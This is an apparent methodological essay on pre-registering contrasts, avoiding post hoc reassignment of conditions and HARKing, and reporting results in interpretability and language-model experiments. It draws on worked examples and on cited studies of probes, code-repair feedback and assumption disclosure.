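New models are a harder test than new prompts. In Naboulsi's original sample, all three base models fabricated less when asked for citations. In a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from 47.8% to 71.7%. This contradicted the claim that citation requests reduce fabrication in base models, though the interaction still held.

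An experimenter needs a pilot to set sensible thresholds, but may also learn from it how the contrast is likely to come out. Suppose an experimenter pilots ten components on 100 prompts per task, and none has any real effect. If the standard error is 5.7 points, the largest of the ten contrasts will be about 8.7 points on average. If the experimenter selects that component and the pilot prompts make up a quarter of the 400 in the main experiment, they add about 2.2 points to the final estimate. Discarding the pilot prompts removes this bias, and writing the new prompts from new templates prevents the quirks of the old ones from carrying over.

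A pilot can also reveal faults that registration alone would leave in the design. Sion originally wanted the probe to identify the last state on the rejected path. In all 300 pilot mazes, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a method could identify it from the rewards without tracing any path. Sion changed the target before recording activations.

A private record is much weaker evidence than a public one. Shan froze the plan in a private archive and states that this was not a public registration. The archive identifies files by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if the file does. A hash can show that a file is unaltered, but outsiders have to take Shan's word for when the file was made and whether there were other plans. Naboulsi used the Open Science Framework, a public registry that dates each entry. An experimenter who wants to keep the plan secret can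 publish only its hash and reveal the file later.

Even a public registration date doesn't prove that the experimenter hadn't already run the experiment. Generating the prompts after that date reduces this doubt, and having an independent group run the registered plan reduces it more.

The strongest objection to registering a contrast in advance is that researchers need freedom to discover things they didn't expect. Nobody could have registered a contrast for the backup heads in GPT-2 small before knowing that such heads might exist. Registration can also lock in a poor design. After the registered test failed, Sion made two discoveries that weren't part of the plan. The probe couldn't reliably read even labels printed in the prompt, and a method could find the target by identifying the state on the chosen path and picking the other one.

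This kind of work can be done in a separate exploratory phase, where the experimenter can change anything but uses only development data. The confirmatory phase then applies one frozen plan to data that nobody has analysed. Sion used the sealed test set once and did all the later diagnosis on development data. Shan required each candidate to pass in both phases. Five of the 36 passed in development, but only one of those also passed in confirmation. Of the other four, two no longer met the accuracy requirement and two failed the test itself. Two more candidates passed only in confirmation. Shan didn't claim them as findings, so the method may have excluded real effects.

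An exploratory result doesn't have to lead to a confirmatory test. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families of mazes would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the development data, and decided not to run it. A null result would have seemed authoritative because the experiment was registered, but it would have been weak evidence that the effect was absent.

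## Reporting results without reassigning conditions

An experimenter with a dated plan can still change the comparison while writing the paper, and few readers will check the plan. Post hoc reassignment means changing what counts as the treatment, the control or the outcome after seeing the results. It can make a failed comparison look successful even if every number in the paper is accurate.

### Four ways to reassign a condition

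Relabelling a control as the treatment because it showed the largest effect can present noise as a real result. Suppose ablating the target component gives a difference-in-differences of 1 point, while ablating one of ten random control components gives 9. The experimenter could report that the random component supplies the bridge entity and use the original target as its control. But the largest of ten estimates tends to be well above zero even if none of the components has a real effect, as in the pilot example in the previous section.

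An experimenter can also raise the triple difference by swapping a damaging control for a weaker one. If the target's difference-in-differences is 32 points and the control's is 12, the triple difference is 20. With a control whose estimate is zero, the triple difference rises to 32, although the target's estimate has not changed.

Experimenters can inflate an estimate by reassigning a task that failed to respond to the other side of the comparison. Suppose three sets of two-hop questions lose 40, 36 and 8 points, and the matched task loses 8. The average two-hop loss is 28 points, so the difference-in-differences is 20. If the experimenter decides that the unresponsive set "doesn't need the step" and counts it as a matched task, the average two-hop loss rises to 38 and the estimate to 30. This is the circular labelling described earlier, and it makes the hypothesis impossible to refute.

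Finally, the experimenter can switch the metric or scale. In the section on parallel trends, the same four accuracies gave +15 percentage points and −0.16 log-odds. Someone who had registered log-odds could report only the positive result in percentage points.

Each of these changes is sometimes justified, since a control may be too destructive or a two-hop question may have a shortcut. The problem is when the results prompt the change and the paper presents the new arrangement as the original one.

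### New hypotheses and corrected errors

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named a closely related practice, "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) also counts as HARKing the unreported removal of hypotheses that the results didn't support.

Reassignment can be harder to notice than HARKing because the stated hypothesis may not change. For example, researchers can keep the hypothesis "Two-hop questions depend on a bridge entity" while changing which component is the target or which tasks count as two-hop. To detect the change, a reader has to compare each condition's role in the plan with its role in the paper.

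Both practices differ from openly proposing a new hypothesis. Hollenbeck and Wright (2017), in *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking*, distinguish secretly putting a post hoc hypothesis in a paper's introduction, which they say is never justified, from openly discussing one after the results, which they consider useful. An experimenter who found an unexpected 9-point effect from a random component would do well to report it, label it as post hoc, and then test it on new data.

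Researchers disagree about how much harm the secret version does. Kerr conceded that its costs might not exceed its benefits. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the twelve potential costs that Kerr listed and thinks that readers can still judge the resulting claim on its merits. For a factorial experiment, that seems right only if the paper reports every cell, because a reader can't compute the original contrast from just the two favourable accuracies out of six.

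Correcting a real error is different from reassigning a condition. The faulty ablation code that Huang found was wrong whatever numbers it produced. A useful test is whether the experimenter can explain the fault without mentioning the result. "The control lowered accuracy too much" fails this test unless the plan set a limit beforehand. Even a genuine correction can be biased if the experimenter looks for faults only after disappointing results, so the paper should also report the original result.

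### Ten comparisons from five conditions

Reassigning conditions can produce a false positive because even a small experiment contains many comparisons. Five conditions, or arms, form ten pairs. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of producing at least one significant result. Comparisons among five arms aren't independent, because each arm appears in four of them. If the arms have equal precision and normally distributed errors, the chance is about 29%. This is still nearly six times the nominal rate, and choosing among scales or subgroups can raise it further.

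İşcan (2026) faced this situation in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, which tested whether small language models write better programs after seeing what was wrong with an earlier attempt. İşcan used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and two sets of programming tasks. A unit was one task given to one model, and İşcan selected 290 units in which all eight earlier programs had failed. Each model then made four new attempts per unit in each of five arms. A unit counted as solved if at least one new program passed both the public tests and a further set of tests that never appeared in the prompt.

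| Arm | What the model saw besides the task | Units solved in the final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | Nothing | 26 |
| Code and facts | Its failing program and up to six tests that the program failed | 26 |
| Facts only | Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| Code and placebo | Its failing program and equally many general reminders | 11 |
| Code only | Its failing program | 8 |

In all three arms with code, the prompt also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a different one.

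An earlier experiment with the same arms had two registered claims. The first, that facts alone would work better than code alone, had a net effect of +15 (units solved only with facts minus units solved only with code; p = 0.030 after correction for multiple tests). The result for the second claim, about the mechanism, was −3, so the two claims together didn't receive a positive verdict.

However, two unplanned comparisons gave larger effects. Fresh attempts and code with facts each beat code alone by 18 units (p = 0.0025 and p = 0.0020, respectively). İşcan had looked at five of the ten possible comparisons. He could easily have presented the study as a test of whether seeing failed code does harm, with the fresh attempts, an ordinary baseline, as the winning condition.

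İşcan calculates that correcting for all ten comparisons would leave p-values of about 0.025 and 0.020, both still below 0.05. However, these p-values are one-sided, which is valid only if the direction was fixed in advance. Also correcting for a free choice of direction would double them to about 0.05 and 0.04.

### One fresh test for each discovery

İşcan treated the two differences as discoveries to test again instead of relying on that correction. Under a rule fixed before the new experiment, each difference could become a registered hypothesis only once. The new analysis could not reuse any program from the discovery run. A hypothesis that failed the new test could not be tested again, because otherwise a researcher could keep repeating the test until it succeeded.

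İşcan estimated the power of the new tests at 72% and 83% if the effects were as large as before, but only 16–38% if they were half as large. Under the plan, a weaker, non-significant effect in the same direction would therefore count as "failed to confirm", not "refuted".

The new experiment used the same 290 units with new random seeds and also tested whether real facts helped more than the placebo. Each pair of numbers shows how many units only the first arm solved, then how many only the second arm solved.

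| Comparison | Discovery run | Fresh test | Net effect in fresh test | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt against code only | 28 and 10 | 25 and 7 | +18 | 0.0021 |
| Code and facts against code only | 27 and 9 | 21 and 3 | +18 | 0.0004 |
| Code and facts against code and placebo | Not reported | 22 and 7 | +15 | 0.0041 |

Both discoveries replicated with the same net effects. The exact match is partly luck, since effects picked for their size usually shrink on retesting, as Huang's did in the pre-committed rerun. The table also shows that the models didn't solve the same units each time.

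The fresh test rules out lucky random seeds as the explanation, but not peculiarities of the 290 units. İşcan also tried 60 units from outside that sample. The net effects of the two promoted comparisons fell to +1 each, and the comparison of facts with placebo reversed to −2. Only three to five units differed between the arms in each comparison, too few to confirm or refute the main results, so it remains open whether the advantage of facts over the placebo would hold on other tasks.

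The apparent benefit of feedback also depends heavily on the control. Code with facts solved 18 more units than code alone, but the same number as fresh attempts, with each of those two arms solving 20 units that the other did not. Code alone is a damaging control, like the harmful filler sentences described earlier, and the facts mostly undid that damage. İşcan reports both comparisons and concludes that feedback repaired a harmful prompt without improving on a fresh start.

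İşcan then divided the units by how close the earlier programs had come to working. Among the 109 where the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, code with facts beat fresh attempts by 10 units (p = 0.015). İşcan reported this as a post hoc subgroup. In follow-up experiments on such units, the two strongest kinds of feedback did no better than placebos of the same shape.

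İşcan also had to correct one of the study's own checks, which treated any program identical to one from the discovery run as a sign of accidental reuse and flagged 34 of 7,000 records. İşcan found that the matching programs came from different random seeds. Some prompts were identical by design, and the models had sometimes written the same program twice. İşcan changed the check to record matching programs without failing the audit, though a reused seed still failed it, and confirmed that the revised check caught a deliberately copied seed. None of the programs or scores changed. The paper reports the original "audit failure" alongside the dated amendment and the new verdict, so readers who distrust the explanation can use the original verdict.

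İşcan recorded the registration in an internal version-control system, which keeps dated copies of files, instead of a public registry. Outsiders still have to trust that there was no earlier failed promotion, as they do with Shan's private archive.

### A status for every analysis

A long study contains too many analyses to describe them all as "registered". In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested whether language models compute values they don't write down, such as a + b when the answer is a + b − c. An appendix lists every analysis with its outcome and status.

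| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and possible verdicts fixed before the run | The activations carried a + b more clearly than the alternatives, but the lead of 11.8 points missed the threshold of 15 |
| Rule before running | A later idea, but with a rule for interpreting the result written before seeing it | Out of all combinations of the inputs, a + b came first in one study and second in another, which weakened the claim |
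| Exploratory | A decision rule fixed in the code before the data, without a frozen registration | A digit from the question leaves a trace in the activations at the end of the prompt |
| Pilot | A trial run to choose the design, with no decision rule | Patching showed where a model uses the bridge entity in two-hop questions |
| Post hoc, no rule | An analysis chosen and interpreted after the fact | Most of a weak effect came from the activations at an equals sign |

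The "rule before running" status is useful because many good ideas come after registration. The experimenter can still commit to an interpretation before seeing the result, even though earlier results may have influenced the choice of analysis.

A status such as "pre-registered" can be true but quite misleading without a qualification. Merin's second study of a + b was pre-registered with a threshold of 2.5 points, but that threshold was set after the first study had missed its threshold of 15. The lead in the second study was 7.5 points, which passes the new threshold but would have failed the old one. Merin says so in the table.

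The labels also let readers follow how an interpretation changed. Merin made ten copies of a question that differed only in one digit. A probe that compared the copies' activations at the end of the prompt identified the digit in 75–98% of cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B, depending on the layer. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it in only 12–14%. An early analysis suggested that the digit was hard to read because it lay along directions in which activations already vary a lot between questions.

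To test this, Merin registered a random-perturbation null. It replaced the digit with a random word, or added random noise to the digit's representation at the input, and measured how crowded the resulting directions were. If crowding were special to digits, these directions should have been less crowded. But the random words' directions were 0.89 times as crowded as the digit's, and the noise directions were 1.07 times as crowded. Crowding was therefore a general property of changes to the prompt. The changes differed instead in how large they were by the end of the prompt. The standard probe could identify the random words in 24–74% of cases because they left a much larger trace.

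Merin revised the interpretation to say that the digit makes a small change, not an unusually crowded one. This doesn't hold in every model. In Ouro-2.6B, the random words did land on quieter directions, and Merin reports that model's result as mixed. The null has the same role as a control intervention in the 2-by-2 design. Without it, an accurate measurement of the digit would have supported a false explanation.

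### A justified change of metric

Merin also changed a metric after seeing results, but this change is easier to defend than most. One test checked whether a model's activations favour a + b in addition problems and a − b in subtraction problems. The original metric was how accurately a probe could read each value.

That version failed a positive control. It couldn't detect a value that Qwen2.5-7B was about to write, even though the model gets that value right in 91% of prompts. Probe accuracy was at its ceiling, since a probe could read even random functions of the two inputs with 99–100% accuracy. Merin replaced accuracy with the share of variance that each value explained and set a threshold using 420 simulated data sets without the mechanism. Merin finalized the new test before trying it on fresh controls, and it passed in two models.

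Changing the metric is acceptable here because the reason for the change came from a case where the answer was known, not from an unwelcome result on the main question. The old and new versions led to the same conclusion on the main addition and subtraction problems, and Merin reports results from both.

The replacement had two weaknesses. One of the fresh controls was unusable because the model's accuracy was 78%, below the required 80%, and Merin chose a substitute model after seeing that result. Later tests on small networks also showed that the new metric responds to values that a network represents but doesn't use. Readers can use the labels and dates to take both into account.

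### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to tell what comparison was planned and what happened to it. The table applies this to the running example, which is invented, including the deviation.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| The registered contrast and its verdict, before any other result | 32 points, 95% interval 24 to 40; positive |
| Every cell, with intervals | Two-hop: intact 80% (74 to 86), target 40% (33 to 47), control 76% (70 to 82). Matched: intact 82% (77 to 87), target 74% (68 to 80), control 78% (72 to 84) |
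| Answers that changed in each direction | Two-hop: 80 turned wrong, none right. Matched: 16 turned wrong, none right |
| The same contrast for the control | 0 points, 95% interval −11 to 11 |
| Other scales | +1.32 in log-odds |
| Deviations, with dates and reasons | 3 March, after the runs: removed two prompts that had more than one right answer; the contrast was 31 points with them |
| Other analyses, with their status and number | Four subgroups examined, all exploratory |
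| Assumptions | General damage would cost both tasks the same number of points |

A report should give results for at least the four cells of the basic 2-by-2 design, including the two intact ones, and for the two control cells if the experiment has a control. It should also give an interval around the contrast, because intervals for the separate cells ignore the pairing of runs.

Reporting the registered contrast first matters most when it fails to show a clear effect. Suppose it had been 4 points, with an interval from −4 to 12, while prompts about rare animals gave 15 points. The plan in the previous section would class this result as "inconclusive", and the report should open with that. The 15 points can follow as an exploratory result, along with the number of subgroups examined to find it.

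Some plans penalise deviations. Under the plan for the fourth experiment in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict on that experiment. This rule prevents researchers from arguing that a deviation was harmless, but it treats trivial and serious deviations alike and gives researchers a reason not to record small ones. Reporting the result with and without the change, as İşcan did with the audits, usually gives the reader more information.

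The plan can also specify which model will be used for the confirmatory test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first evaluated 14 existing models, then registered a single confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. It labels the results for five later models as exploratory follow-ups. Because the release date determined which model was used, the researchers couldn't present whichever model gave the best result as the confirmatory test.

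### Should papers have to state their assumptions?

Reporting every cell doesn't explain why the contrast measures what the paper claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers about the internal mechanisms of neural networks should have to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. They borrow the idea from economics, where researchers are expected to say what must be true for a comparison to reveal a cause, and they propose five requirements.

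| Requirement | How the running example could meet it |
|---|---|
| Say in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only associations | It is causal: two-hop questions need something that the component supplies |
| Name the strategy for identifying the cause | Difference-in-differences, with a matched task and a control intervention |
| List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each | Parallel trends; correct task labels; the same intervention in both tasks |
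| For each core assumption, test it, vary it or say what would count against it | A large difference-in-differences for the control would count against parallel trends |
| Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails | If general damage costs the two-hop task 10 points more than the matched task, 22 of the 32 points remain |

Lin and Liu's main complaint is that researchers report a successful measurement in place of an assumption. In activation patching, a large effect shows that the patch changed the output, but not that the information took the proposed route, since the patch might have activated a parallel route that the model doesn't normally use. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, raise the related problem that several different features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between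 them. They want claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to show that disclosure of identification assumptions is rare. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tested whether an assumption was false, but three partly examined how much their conclusions depended on one. An audit of 30 papers also found no such sections.

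The larger audit is weak evidence for that last point. Its two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't check whether the main text had such a section. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed only 57% of the time, little better than chance. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may be unclear too. The audit of ten papers covered the main text, but it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample. It shows that prominent papers omit such sections, but not how often.

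Lin and Liu want major conferences to add the requirements to their submission checklists, and they answer three objections. One is that this research is engineering, which needs working methods more than proofs of causation. They reply that the requirements apply only to papers that use causal language. Authors could therefore easily avoid the requirements by replacing "causes" with "is associated with" and letting readers draw the causal conclusion themselves.

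Another objection is that the field is too young for formal disclosure. Lin and Liu reply that they don't impose a theory of causation and only ask authors to state what their methods already assume. But authors can only list assumptions they know about, and few would have thought to rule out backup heads before anyone had found one. A mandatory list could make a paper look more complete than it is, although it would at least give later critics specific assumptions to test.

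The hardest objection to answer seems to be that compulsory sections turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones, yet they also supply templates for authors to copy. A sentence such as "we assume parallel trends" takes seconds to add, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether the author gave it any thought. Reviewers can much more easily check whether a paper reports all the cells and puts the registered contrast first. Conferences could reasonably make those two requirements compulsory now, and encourage authors to discuss their assumptions without requiring a fixed form.
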